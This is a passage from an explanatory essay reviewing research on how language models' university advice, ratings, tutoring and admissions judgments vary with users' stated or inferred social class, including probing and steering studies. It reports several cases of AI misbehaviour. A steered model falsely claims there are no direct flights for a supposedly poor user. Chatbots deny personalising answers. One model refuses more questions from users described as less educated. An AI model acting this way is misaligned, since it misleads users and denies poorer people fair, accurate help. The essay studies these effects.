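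The models also drew on a narrow set of universities. Across all answers to the basic request, Gemma named only 96 different universities in 22 countries, Mistral named 229 in 27, and Llama named 481 in 61. Gemma's 22 countries are too few to include the home countries of all 40 nationalities, which means many students can't have received any suggestions at home from it.

The likely cause is that famous universities appear more often in the text that models are trained on, including in lists of good places to study.

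Earlier evidence that models favour elite universities comes from tasks other than recommending where a student should apply. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 72% figure for top-ranked institutions, but that figure comes from asking models to invent the backgrounds of technology workers, so it has limited relevance here. The models gave those workers degrees from a few elite universities far more often than such degrees appear in real workers' profiles.

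In the paper's own experiments, four models, including the same version of Llama, scored candidates with otherwise identical credentials out of ten. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). A second experiment separated prestige from country by adding a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige raised scores by 0.19 points overall, but its effect wasn't clearly different from zero for scholarships and graduate admissions, the area closest to this subject. The models' preference for candidates from famous universities is therefore measurable but small, and it may not explain the strong preference for those universities in lists.

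If a low-income label weakens the chatbots' default pull towards famous universities, a low-income student may get a more realistic list than a high-income student with the same academic record. The audit can't distinguish this explanation of the class gap from filtering, because its student profiles don't include academic records.

### Missing answers and old models

The paper gives the size of the audit as 10,800 queries, 21,600 responses and 32,400 generated answers. These totals match one, two and three versions of the request, each with 360 profiles, three models and ten runs. They may count different parts of the work, although the paper gives both 21,600 and 32,400 as the total for all versions. Llama covered 58 countries according to the abstract and 61 according to the appendix.

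The counts for each model are a more serious problem. Each model should have made 10,800 suggestions, with three universities in each of 3,600 answers. The paper lists 6,900 "responses" to the basic request for Gemma, 13,176 for Llama and 10,994 for Mistral. If these are suggestions, more than a third of Gemma's are missing, and Llama made more than the request allowed.

Gemma may have named fewer than three universities in some answers, or the team may have been unable to read them. The 300-token limit on answers could also have cut off longer lists. Missing suggestions wouldn't distort the comparison much if they were spread evenly across the classes, but they could distort it a lot if Gemma gave low-class students shorter or less readable lists, especially if the team scored the missing places as 0. The paper doesn't break the counts down by class.

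The models are also a poor guide to what students now use. All three were small when released, and the Llama version dates from July 2024. Shailya and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to models with 30 billion parameters or more, or to commercial systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which now have successors. A newer model might have more information about scholarships, prompt the student for grades before answering, or respond differently to the phrase "low-class". It might also distinguish more finely between rich and poor students, so greater capability wouldn't guarantee a smaller gap.

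No published study appears to have repeated the class comparison on current models. The closest recent work tests other tasks. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* measures ratings, and *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* has models act as admissions officers. A model could treat poor applicants fairly in that role and still leave good universities off the lists it gives poor students, or do the opposite.

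## Does the model take class as a sign of ability?

A chatbot that suggests less prestigious universities to poorer students could be treating poverty as a sign that they are academically weaker or that they can't pay. Either is possible with the basic request that Shailya and colleagues used. They asked where the student had a good chance of acceptance but gave no grades, so a model might guess at them. They also mentioned the student's "financial background", which could suggest a tight budget.

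"Assumption" is only shorthand here, because a model's answers can vary as if it held a belief about poor students even if it doesn't. But the two assumptions predict different answers when the request changes.

| Change to the request | If class stands for ability | If class stands for budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about something free, such as a gifted programme at a public school | The class gap appears here too | No gap |
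| Add the student's grades | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| Say that all costs are covered | The gap stays | The gap shrinks |

The last change needs careful wording, because a merit scholarship would cover the costs but also be evidence of ability. No published study appears to have made all three changes to a request for university recommendations. Studies of other tasks have made the first two.

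Economists call judging a student's ability by income class *statistical discrimination*. As *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) explains, a decision-maker with imperfect information about a person uses the person's group to infer what is missing. In taste-based discrimination, the decision-maker instead turns away a qualified person out of dislike for the group. Statistical discrimination may fade when the decision-maker has better information about the person.

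*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a simple model of this, proposed by the economist Edmund Phelps in 1972, in which an employer estimates workers' productivity from an unreliable signal and from their group. Applied to students, a common version of the model gives

$$\text{inferred ability} = (1-w)\,\mu_g + w\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability that the student's grades suggest, $\mu_g$ is the average ability that the judge expects in group $g$, and $w$ is the weight given to the grades, from 0 to 1. For a rich and a poor student with the same grades, the gap in inferred ability is $(1-w)(\mu_{rich}-\mu_{poor})$. Without grades, $w$ is 0 and the gap equals the full difference between the group averages. If $w$ is 0.75, a quarter of that difference remains.

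### Judgments in which price plays no part

The ratings in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, by Adamczyk and colleagues, cover school decisions as well as advice about college. The team wrote 900 short case descriptions and made 15 versions of each. The control version used only the label "a student", and the other 14 gave a class, an immigrant background, or a race and gender. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, were told to act as an experienced school counsellor and answer three questions about every version. Each of the 243,000 answers was a single letter, which the team converted to a score from 1 to 4.

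The least detailed descriptions said only that, for example, a low-income student was being evaluated for college recommendations. With these descriptions, the models rated low-income students below the control and affluent students above it. The gap between the two groups was 0.98 points in graduation planning and 0.89 in college counselling. Almost nine in ten answers moving by one step would equal a gap of 0.89.

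The answers to the college question range from joining the workforce to attending a good university, and none of them names an institution. A model could put a poor student and a rich student in the top category and still recommend Texas to one and Stanford to the other, or it could rate them differently and recommend the same universities to both.

The ratings help separate ability from budget, because none of the questions mentions cost. The college-counselling score averages the college question with one about the student's potential (from below average to exceptional) and one about their future (from service work to a professional career). Adamczyk and colleagues also found class gaps in course placement and gifted identification, with the models steering affluent students towards advanced classes and enrichment more often. Public schools usually provide both at no cost to the family.

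Still, some of the questions ask for a forecast rather than a judgment of ability. A model might rate a poor student as less likely to succeed because the student has a job after school or no quiet place to study. It might also give a lower score for the student's future because fewer poor students reach professional careers, whatever their talent. The question about potential is the clearest test of perceived ability, but the paper reports its results only as part of an average. The team has published its data, so anyone could analyse that question alone.

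The models' ratings also didn't just follow American statistics. Low-income students and Black students are both under-represented at selective colleges, but the label "African American female" raised the college-counselling rating by 0.37 when the models had no other information. Adamczyk and colleagues think this probably reflects overcorrection in training. If so, it didn't extend to the class labels.

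Tutoring provides a further test, since a family's budget shouldn't affect how a tutor explains a subject. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told models to explain a subject to a student with a stated characteristic, such as "low-income", and to suit the explanation to the student's experience and prior knowledge. They scored the explanations with formulas that estimate the US school grade needed to read a text. The three main models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all wrote simpler explanations for low-income students than for high-income ones.

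The content of the explanations also changed. When GPT-4o explained exchange rates, it gave the low-income student an example about trading apples for oranges, and suggested that the high-income student might be involved in international business.

When the models had to choose from ready-made texts instead of writing their own, the pattern was mixed or reversed. Gemini and Llama tended to choose harder texts for the less privileged groups. Even these results may fit the idea that the models take class as a sign of ability, because the team also tested the labels "beginner", "average" and "expert", and the income labels produced much the same pattern in nearly all experiments. GPT-4o often gave both "expert" and "high-income" students easier texts than expected, and explained that advanced students were best suited to "high-level" explanations. It may have interpreted "high-level" as a broad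 overview, in which case it chose easier texts for high-income students because it treated them as advanced.

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Compounding Disadvantage*, using Indian and American student profiles on four models, including GPT-4o. None of the profiles contained performance data. Every model gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students, with significant effects of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. Measured in school grade levels, the difference could be small. For problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini wrote at a grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones.

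Readability formulas mostly measure the lengths of words and sentences, so a lower score doesn't mean worse teaching, and a simpler explanation may be better. But a student's budget doesn't easily explain these results. They are consistent with an assumption that poorer students know less, which might reflect worse schooling rather than lower talent. Either could lead a model to expect weaker grades, so the distinction might make little difference to which universities it recommends.

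*EduFair-Bench* (2026), a study of tutoring, gives the model either a student's school year, subject and family background or only a name that suggests the student's gender or ethnicity.

### What grades remove

If the models use class as a substitute for missing grades, supplying the grades should shrink the gap. In the study by Adamczyk and colleagues, the average size of the class effects, ignoring their direction, fell from 0.31 when the models had only a label to 0.08 when the description gave average marks and attendance, such as a grade point average of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance. About a quarter of the effect remained, as the formula predicts when grades have a weight of roughly 0.75.

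The true remainder may be even smaller. Each group's rating differs slightly from the control by chance, and because the average ignores direction, differences above and below the control add up as bias instead of canceling out. The average would therefore be above zero even if the models treated all classes alike.

The precision of a student's description, rather than its length, reduced the effect of the class label. Across all the labels, the average effect was 0.19 with vague descriptions such as "hardworking and engaged in class" and 0.07 with concrete figures. A student who gives a chatbot an average mark may therefore reduce the label's effect more than one who claims to work hard.

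The label-only ratings are also an extreme case. DeepSeek Chat, whose results were the most typical of the six models, rated low-income students only 0.03 below the control on average across the descriptions. Larger effects in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. When a description was vague and negative, for example, nearly every label raised the rating above the control, as if the student's background were an excuse for missed assignments.

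The amount of bias varied widely across the six models. GPT-5.2 showed the least, with only one of the 14 labels, "working-class", making a statistically significant difference to its average ratings. Grok 4.1 Fast had the steepest class gradient, with the largest penalties for low-income and working-class students and the largest bonus for affluent ones. GPT-5-nano, from the same company as GPT-5.2, was close to the six-model average. These differences show that a model doesn't have to treat class as strong evidence about a student, even when it has little other information.

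In other studies, giving the model evidence of ability hasn't always removed the gap. Zheng (2024), in *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to recommend ten subjects to Californian school leavers. The prompt gave each student's percentile in a state science test, along with race, gender and whether the student was socioeconomically disadvantaged. Disadvantaged students' lists scored about 30% lower on a measure of how many science and technology subjects they included and how high those subjects ranked. The gap appeared at every level of test score.

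That 30% compares scores for whole lists, so Zheng's description of it as the "chance" of a science recommendation isn't quite accurate. The result still conflicts with a simple version of the ability assumption, because a science score is better evidence of aptitude for science than family income is. The model may have given the score too little weight. It may also have linked disadvantage with certain subjects because the two often appear together in its training text, without judging ability or budget. The same could happen with universities if the text more often describes poor students at state universities and rich students at Oxford.

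Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with Indian student profiles. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) admit students through a highly competitive exam, so a place at one is strong evidence of ability in mathematics and science. When the team gave every student a place at an IIT and added income to the profile, low-income and middle-income students from disadvantaged castes still got explanations about 0.9 school grades simpler than those for high-income students from privileged castes. That figure combines income and caste, so the effect of income alone may be smaller.

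Marking is a stronger test, because the model can see the student's work. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, had eight older models mark two versions of a maths assignment 30 times each. The calculations were identical, but in one version a family bought quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive supermarket, and in the other a family bought rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. GPT-4 Turbo marked the Dollar General version about 2 percentage points lower, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked it about 10 points lower.

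Five of the other models gave every copy of both versions the same mark, and the sixth showed no significant difference. Some models gave full marks to work that was only two-thirds correct, so they could not give a higher mark to a version they preferred. The poorer version also mentioned quinceañeras, a Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday, so the two models that marked identical answers differently may have responded to ethnicity as well as class.

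### Poor applicants before an admissions officer

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, by Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), found that models acting as admissions officers accepted poor applicants more often than richer ones, which suggests that models don't always take poverty as a sign of weakness. The team created 30,000 imaginary applicants and had four small models act as admissions committee members at 60 American colleges, using about five million prompts.

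Each profile gave the applicant's grades, admissions test score, activities, leadership roles and awards. It also gave four clues to class: postcode, type of school, whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver (which lets low-income applicants apply for free), and whether they were a first-generation student (roughly, one whose parents hadn't been to college). The team gave richer applicants somewhat better test scores on average, as in real data, and then compared applicants in the same fifth of academic performance.

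The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of admission are the chance of getting in divided by the chance of being rejected, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. When the prompt didn't state the college's exact acceptance rate, Mistral gave fee-waiver applicants 2.04 times the odds of admission it gave others. That would raise a 20% chance to about 34%. First-generation status multiplied the odds by another 5.75, which would raise the chance to about 75% for an applicant with both.

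The paper's text gives a range of 1.86 to 5.87 for how much fee waivers multiplied the odds in this setting, but its results table shows 1.86 to 2.25. The 5.87 may be an error, since it is close to Mistral's result for first-generation students. When the prompt did state the acceptance rate, the odds ratios for fee waivers ranged from 1.59 for Qwen to 4.15 for Gemma.

These preferences were large even compared with the effect of academic performance. Moving up one performance quintile multiplied the odds of admission from Mistral by 2.94. First-generation status raised the odds about as much as moving up 1.6 quintiles for Mistral and 2.6 for Qwen. Real colleges, by contrast, usually list grades as very important and first-generation status only as something they consider.

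In a smaller run, the models had to explain their reasoning in up to five sentences before deciding. The abstract says that this amplified the preference for poorer applicants, while a heading in the results says that it weakened the effects of class. The odds ratios are mixed:

| Marker and setting | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee waiver, decision only | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 | – |
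| Fee waiver, with explanation | 3.67 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| First generation, decision only | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 | – |
| First generation, with explanation | 1.38 | 3.54 | 7.22 | 3.38 |

When the models had to explain their decisions, the effect of first-generation status fell in all three models that can be compared, while the effect of a fee waiver rose in two and fell in one. For an applicant with both markers, multiplying the ratios gives a stronger preference in Gemma (from 4.3 to 5.1) and a weaker one in Mistral (from 11.7 to 6.0) and Qwen (from 19.2 to 15.2). Llama can't be compared because it rejected nearly every applicant when it didn't have to explain its decisions.

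The abstract's claim fits the wording of the models' explanations better than it fits the odds. About two-thirds of the explanations mentioned first-generation status, and the models often cited hardship to justify admitting applicants with weak records. But Nghiem and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its decision, so these explanations don't show that hardship changed the result.

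### Why one model can do both

The admissions study used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the same model that recommended much lower-ranked universities to poorer students in the audit by Shailya and colleagues. Both studies also used Llama 3.1, apparently in the same size. Nghiem and colleagues call it a 7-billion-parameter model, but Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. Nghiem and colleagues also ran compressed copies of the models and always took the most likely next token, whereas Shailya and colleagues let the models' answers vary. These differences seem unlikely to turn a strong preference for one class into a strong preference for the other.

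The two sets of results are hard to reconcile because the student in the audit asks for universities where they have a good chance of acceptance. When acting as an admissions officer, Mistral gave poorer American applicants a better chance than richer ones with similar records. If it had applied the same judgment when advising students, poorer students should have received the more ambitious lists.

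Grades probably explain part of the difference. Every applicant in the admissions study had grades, which the audit's basic request left out. In the ratings by Adamczyk and colleagues, though, grades mostly shrank the class effects towards zero. That would explain why a model stops penalising poor applicants, but not why it favours them so strongly.

A small change to the formula shows how grades could reverse the gap. Suppose money also buys better grades, through tutoring or a quiet place to work. A judge who knows this would subtract each group's usual advantage, $r_g$, from what the grades suggest. For a rich and a poor student with the same grades, the gap in inferred ability becomes

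$$(1-w)(\mu_{rich}-\mu_{poor}) - w\,(r_{rich}-r_{poor})$$

Suppose the judge expects rich students to be 0.6 points more able on average, and thinks money adds 0.3 points to their grades. Without grades, the judge rates the rich student 0.6 points higher. If both students have the same grades and the judge gives those grades a weight of 0.8, the judge rates the poor student 0.12 points higher, because the same grades are more impressive from someone who had less help.

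One result from Adamczyk and colleagues follows this pattern. They asked the models whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside factors. When the description was positive but vague, the models blamed lack of effort 0.23 points more for working-class students than for the control. When the description gave average marks and attendance, the models were 0.29 points more sympathetic to working-class students than to the control.

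The role a model is asked to play may also affect its recommendations. American colleges often describe their admissions as holistic, meaning they judge an applicant's record in light of their circumstances. Guidance for colleges and applicants discusses this at length, so a model asked to act as an admissions officer may have learned to give extra credit to a first-generation applicant with decent grades. "Fee waiver: yes" belongs to the same kind of text. A model may have learned very different associations for "low-class", which is not a term from that kind of text.

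Several details suggest that the models were applying a learned rule of this kind rather mechanically. In their explanations, the models counted not being a first-generation student against almost half of the applicants who weren't, according to labels assigned by another language model. Admissions officers doing proper holistic review wouldn't mark down a strong applicant for having educated parents. Less explicit signs of class slightly favoured richer applicants. A postcode one-fifth higher in the income range raised the odds of admission by 3–8%, and applicants from private schools did slightly better than those from public ones. The models favoured poorer applicants when the profile named a recognised form of disadvantage, but not when it only hinted at one.

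An assumption about the student's budget could also explain the difference between the two results. An admissions officer can accept a poor applicant without considering how they will pay, but an adviser has good reason to consider it. Mistral could therefore rate a poor student as a strong candidate for Stanford and still leave it off the student's list because of the fees. The admissions results are evidence against the idea that these models rate poor students as weaker in every setting, but they don't rule out that the models assume poor students have limited budgets.

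An experiment on one model could separate these explanations. The model would see the same students, with the same class labels, both with and without grades, and would act as an adviser in some trials and an admissions officer in others. In some of the adviser trials, the prompt would also say that all costs were covered. If adding grades closed the gap between classes in the adviser's lists, the model had probably been using class as a sign of ability. If only covering the costs closed it, cost would be the more likely reason. If neither did, the model might be repeating an association between class and certain universities.

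Shailya and colleagues have already collected some of the necessary answers. One version of their request adds that the student has "a strong academic record with distinction and stellar internships". They report that academic context did not overcome the models' biases, but their detailed results for this version cover gender and choice of subject, not how university prestige varies by class. The 10,800 answers to that request could show whether Mistral still suggests lower-ranked universities to a poor student with an excellent record.

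## Class that the user never states

A student who doesn't want money to affect a chatbot's suggestions could avoid mentioning it. This won't work if other details in the conversation reveal the student's class and affect the suggestions.

A student's class can affect a chatbot's recommendations in three ways that are hidden from the student. With *unstated class*, the student never mentions money, but some other clue, such as the name of a school, changes the answer. With an *unnoticed effect*, the student does mention money, perhaps to ask about scholarships, but doesn't know that this also changed which universities the chatbot recommended. With an *unexplained effect*, the chatbot gives reasons for its list but leaves out the student's class, even though class affected the list.

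One answer can involve more than one of these. Leaving money out of the request may prevent an unnoticed effect, but it doesn't remove other clues. Shailya and colleagues stated a class in every request of their main test, so their results apply only to unnoticed effects.

MIT News' *Study* describes a similar test of education, another part of SES. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short biography before factual and science questions, and varied the person's schooling, command of English and home country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less formal education. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% with no biography. This result is also relevant to unnoticed effects, but the models are more than two years old and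 the test didn't cover income or choosing a university.

### How class shows in writing

Some clues to class are fairly obvious. A student might name a fee-paying school, give a postcode, or ask for universities that would let them keep a weekend job. The supermarkets in the marking test and the postcodes in the simulated admissions were similar clues, so both experiments bear on unstated class. However, the admissions profiles also contained plainer signs, such as fee waivers.

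Where a student lives is an awkward clue to income because students often have good reason to mention it. Someone who wants to live at home while studying has to say where home is, which gives the model both a real constraint and a hint about income.

Earlier conversations can supply clues too. MIT News points to features such as ChatGPT's Memory, which keeps information about a user between conversations. Suppose a student asks in March how to apply for free school meals, and in October asks for a list of universities without mentioning money. If the chatbot adds notes from March to the text that the model works from, that text will include a clue to the student's class, which the student may have forgotten giving.

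Vocabulary and subject matter are less obvious clues to a user's class. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United States and Britain for *The AI Gap*, a study of how people of different classes write to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing and each shared up to ten of their latest chatbot prompts, for a total of 6,482. The team counted steps 1–3 as lower class, 4–7 as middle and 8–10 as upper.

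| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of the words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting or similar politeness | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with jargon, such as "generate" for "write" | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The difference in length between the lower and upper classes is statistically significant, and so is the upper class's more abstract language. The differences in greetings and jargon are not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents "hello" and "thank you" as signs of lower socioeconomic status.

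The topics people asked about probably reveal their class more than their phrasing does. Lower-class participants asked about reducing debt, the cheapest places to live in the United States, and jobs that need no experience or degree. Upper-class participants asked about how long to invest and strategies for managing a team. Only the upper class had a distinct cluster of prompts about travel destinations.

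Even so, a single prompt usually reveals little about the user's class. Bassignana and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict class from the words in a prompt, ignoring their order. It had a macro-F1 score of 39.25 out of 100, compared with 25.02 for always choosing the most common class. Macro-F1 measures how well a classifier finds the members of each class while avoiding false alarms, and it gives the three classes equal weight.

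That baseline is easy to beat because it scores zero on two of the three classes. Guessing at random in proportion to the size of each class would score about 33. The words in a prompt therefore raised the score only about six points above random guessing.

A chatbot may be able to do better than this classifier, because a language model can use the meaning of a sentence as well as its individual words. It may also have many messages to go on. If each message is $r$ times as likely to come from a lower-class user as from an upper-class one, and the messages are independent, then

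$$\text{odds after } n \text{ messages} = \text{odds before} \times r^n$$

Suppose $r$ is 1.2 and the two classes start out equally likely. One message then raises the probability that the user is lower-class from 50% to 55%, and twenty such messages raise it to about 97%. Real messages from one person overlap a lot, so the evidence would build up more slowly. Lower-class participants also used chatbots less often, so a chatbot would have less of their writing to remember.

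Bassignana and colleagues show that ordinary prompts contain clues to class that the user never states. They did not study how chatbots responded, so their results don't show whether those clues affect a model's answers.

### What models infer from stereotypes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models respond to clues of this kind. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The imaginary users varied in age, gender, race and socioeconomic status (high or low). Some stated one of these attributes when introducing themselves, and others didn't. Each user then sent six messages asking for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

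The details were neutral in some conversations, such as a fondness for bread, and stereotypical in others, such as miso soup for Asian users. One of the details for low SES was that the user's friends joked about them being lazy. Unlike the real patterns in Bassignana and colleagues' survey, this is an insulting stereotype and no evidence that someone is poor. A model that inferred class from it would be unfair and often wrong.

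The team tested in four ways whether the models had inferred a user's attributes. It asked them directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", and indirectly, with requests whose answers should depend on the user's background. It also inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and measured the probability the model assigned to each possible continuation. Finally, it used *linear probes*, small classifiers that predict an attribute from the numbers inside the model.

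When users stated their socioeconomic status at the start, the models retained it through six rounds of neutral conversation. After those rounds, the models still assigned the stated class a higher probability than the other class at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A student who mentions a low income early in a conversation therefore can't assume the model will have dropped it by the time they ask for universities.

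When users did not state their identity, stereotypes appeared to have no effect on the models' answers to direct questions, which named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. But the internal measures changed a lot. The probe on Gemma classed the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian details, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. Some indirect answers also changed. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

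The clearest effects involved race and gender, so this is only indirect evidence about class. It shows that models of this size can infer an unstated attribute from small talk, which is a reason to expect that they can also infer class when the details a user mentions are strongly associated with it.

The experiment also shows that asking a chatbot what it has inferred is a poor check. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kantharuban and others in which chatbots' college recommendations matched actual enrolment less closely for Black users than for white users. When asked, the chatbots didn't report personalising their answers. This finding concerns race rather than class, but race was also an attribute that users hadn't stated.

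### Reading class from inside a model

A model's own account is unreliable, so some researchers look at its internal calculations instead. When a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used four steps to try to read users' SES from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model from 2023.

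1. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama write 3,000 conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user of lower, middle or upper SES. GPT-4 read the conversations and agreed with the intended class in 95% of them.
2. They added the start of a sentence, "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", after the user's last message. They recorded the activations at the final word, which gave 5,120 numbers for each layer.
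3. They used 80% of the conversations to train one probe for each class. A probe learns how much weight to give each of the 5,120 numbers so that, for example, the total is high for lower-class users and low for everyone else.
4. They tested the probes on the other 600 conversations.

If $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ the list of weights, the probe's estimate of the probability that the user belongs to a class is

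$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

The term $\theta \cdot x$ is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 1 and 0.5, the total would be 1.5 and the probability about 82%. The probe is called linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. This limits what it can compute, so a high score suggests that the information was already in the activations in a simple form.

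In the best layer, the probes identified socioeconomic status correctly in 97% of the test conversations. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model has an internal "user model", a representation of the person using it.

### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answers. To test whether this information mattered, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and looked at what the model wrote. They did this by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations as the model generated each token:

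$$x' = x + Nv$$

Here $v$ is a direction taken from a probe's weights, such as the direction of lower SES, and $N$ is the strength of the push. The team used a strength of 8 across ten of the model's layers. For this purpose, it trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. At that point the model is about to answer the user's request rather than complete a sentence about the user's class.

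They then took 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on SES. For each question, the model wrote one answer with its activations pushed towards high SES and one with them pushed towards low SES, and GPT-4 had to identify which was which. It was right on 29 of the 30 questions (97%), when guessing would get about 15 right. When the directions came from the original reading probes instead, it was right on 28.

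This score measures whether the two answers differ recognisably, not whether either is worse. For example, if the low-SES answer to a question about holidays suggested cheaper hotels, that would count as a success, and many low-income users would be pleased with it.

One answer about travel to Hawaii is harder to defend. When Chen and colleagues first asked, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user to low SES, it answered that no direct flights were available. A helpful answer for someone with little money might recommend a connecting flight because it costs less. This answer made a false statement about which flights exist and gave no sign that the user's supposed class had affected it.

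The same kind of error would matter a great deal in university advice. A student who is wrongly told that a university offers no funding to international applicants will probably cross it off, while one who is told only that it is expensive can still look for a scholarship. Chen and colleagues don't report such a case, and the Hawaii answer is a single example from an old model. But that answer shows that an assumption about class can change what a model presents as fact, as well as what it recommends.

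The team built these probes into a dashboard that lets users see and correct the model's apparent picture of them.

### What counting words can achieve

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) casts doubt on what the 97% reading accuracy shows. Garg argues that a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a much simpler method on the same text. Garg trained classifiers on the conversations from Chen and colleagues, using only counts of short sequences in the text and no language model activations. These classifiers scored 92–98% on the four attributes. The reading probes had scored 94–98%, and all of their scores fell within the simple classifiers' margin of error.

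Garg calls the simple method's score the *floor* and the best possible score the *ceiling*, and measures how much of the distance between them a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If counting words scored 60% and the highest possible score were 100%, a probe that scored 97% would close more than nine-tenths of the gap between them. The probe would be no improvement if counting words also scored 97%.

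Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the words of the conversation. Garg's result makes that argument look weak, since the words alone were enough to reach the same accuracy.

The problem comes mainly from the conversations. Chen and colleagues told the models that wrote them to make each one reflect the user's attribute, so the imaginary users displayed their class in nearly everything they wrote, which real people don't do. On the real prompts that Bassignana and colleagues collected, a word-counting classifier did only slightly better than guessing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Garg's classifiers had whole conversations and the word-counting classifier had single prompts. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a probe with 97% accuracy on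 role-played users would do much worse on actual students.

Garg also found that the simple classifiers dropped to 76–90% when trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations generated by Llama. Some of their success therefore came from patterns specific to one model's writing. A probe that stayed much more accurate after the same switch would be stronger evidence that Llama represents something about the user beyond the text of the conversation.

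Garg concludes that the accuracies can "neither establish nor rule out" that the model has an internal representation of its users. When the text makes the user's class obvious, a probe could identify it whether the model represents that class or merely passes on the words.

The probes in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study seem less open to this criticism, although Garg didn't examine them. They were trained on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information, then tested on users who mentioned only things like miso soup. A word-counting classifier with the same training would have no basis for connecting miso soup with being Asian, so the connection must come from the language model. But both teams' reading probes have another weakness because they worked on a sentence that prompted the model to guess the user's attribute. The model might not make that guess when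 it answers an ordinary question.

### Why the intervention is a separate question

Garg's criticism applies to reading class from the activations, not to changing them. The intervention changed only the activations, not the user's question, so the question's wording can't explain why the answers differed. Garg says the floor-and-ceiling method doesn't test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads. The 29 successes out of 30 are still evidence that some directions inside the model affect its answers in ways that people associate with class.

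The intervention shows how Llama answers if something makes it treat the user as poor, but not whether a poor student's own writing would do this. The clues in real prompts are faint, and a student's messages might never move the model as far along those directions as Chen and colleagues did. Similarly, adding the words "I am poor" to a request would change many answers without showing that the model would have guessed it.

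Researchers could combine the methods of these studies to test whether a model uses class that the user never states. They could place real messages from poorer and richer people before an identical request for universities, and measure how far each set of messages moves the model's activations along the class direction. They could then cancel that movement and see whether the university lists for the two groups became more alike. If the lists differed at first and the difference then disappeared, the model would have been using unstated class. If the difference stayed the same, something else would be causing it, perhaps the topics of the messages.

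### Google results in rich and poor areas

The largest test of unstated class in college search involved Google, not a chatbot. *How Online Algorithms Rig the College Search Process* (Powers, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, describes an audit by Lincoln Quillian and Carson Phillips of Northwestern University. Over eight weeks in December 2023 and January 2024, they simulated college-related searches from every US zip code with more than 100 residents, then matched the results to census data on each area.

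The researchers judged colleges by completion rates, loan defaults, graduates' earnings and mobility rates, and sorted them into four groups: good outcomes, high mobility, fair outcomes and poor outcomes. Colleges with poor outcomes made up about 30% of the results at household incomes of $50,000, and less than 10% at incomes above $150,000. Searches from affluent areas were up to three times as likely to return the colleges with the best outcomes. Searches from poorer areas returned more for-profit colleges.

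These incomes describe areas, not individual students. A poor student in a rich zip code would presumably see much the same results as their neighbours. The audit therefore tests how results change when a search reveals where someone lives, which is only a rough indicator of class.

Colleges that did well in the *Mobility Report Cards* data also appeared more often in results for affluent areas, even though many of them admit and fund large numbers of low-income students. Quillian told Powers that the results seemed especially harmful for high-achieving students in low-income areas because the results often led those students towards bad choices.

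Quillian and Phillips repeated the experiment in 2025, after Google began showing AI summaries with its search results, and found a similar pattern. This part of the audit is the most similar to a test of chatbots, although students can explain what they want in a conversation with a chatbot.

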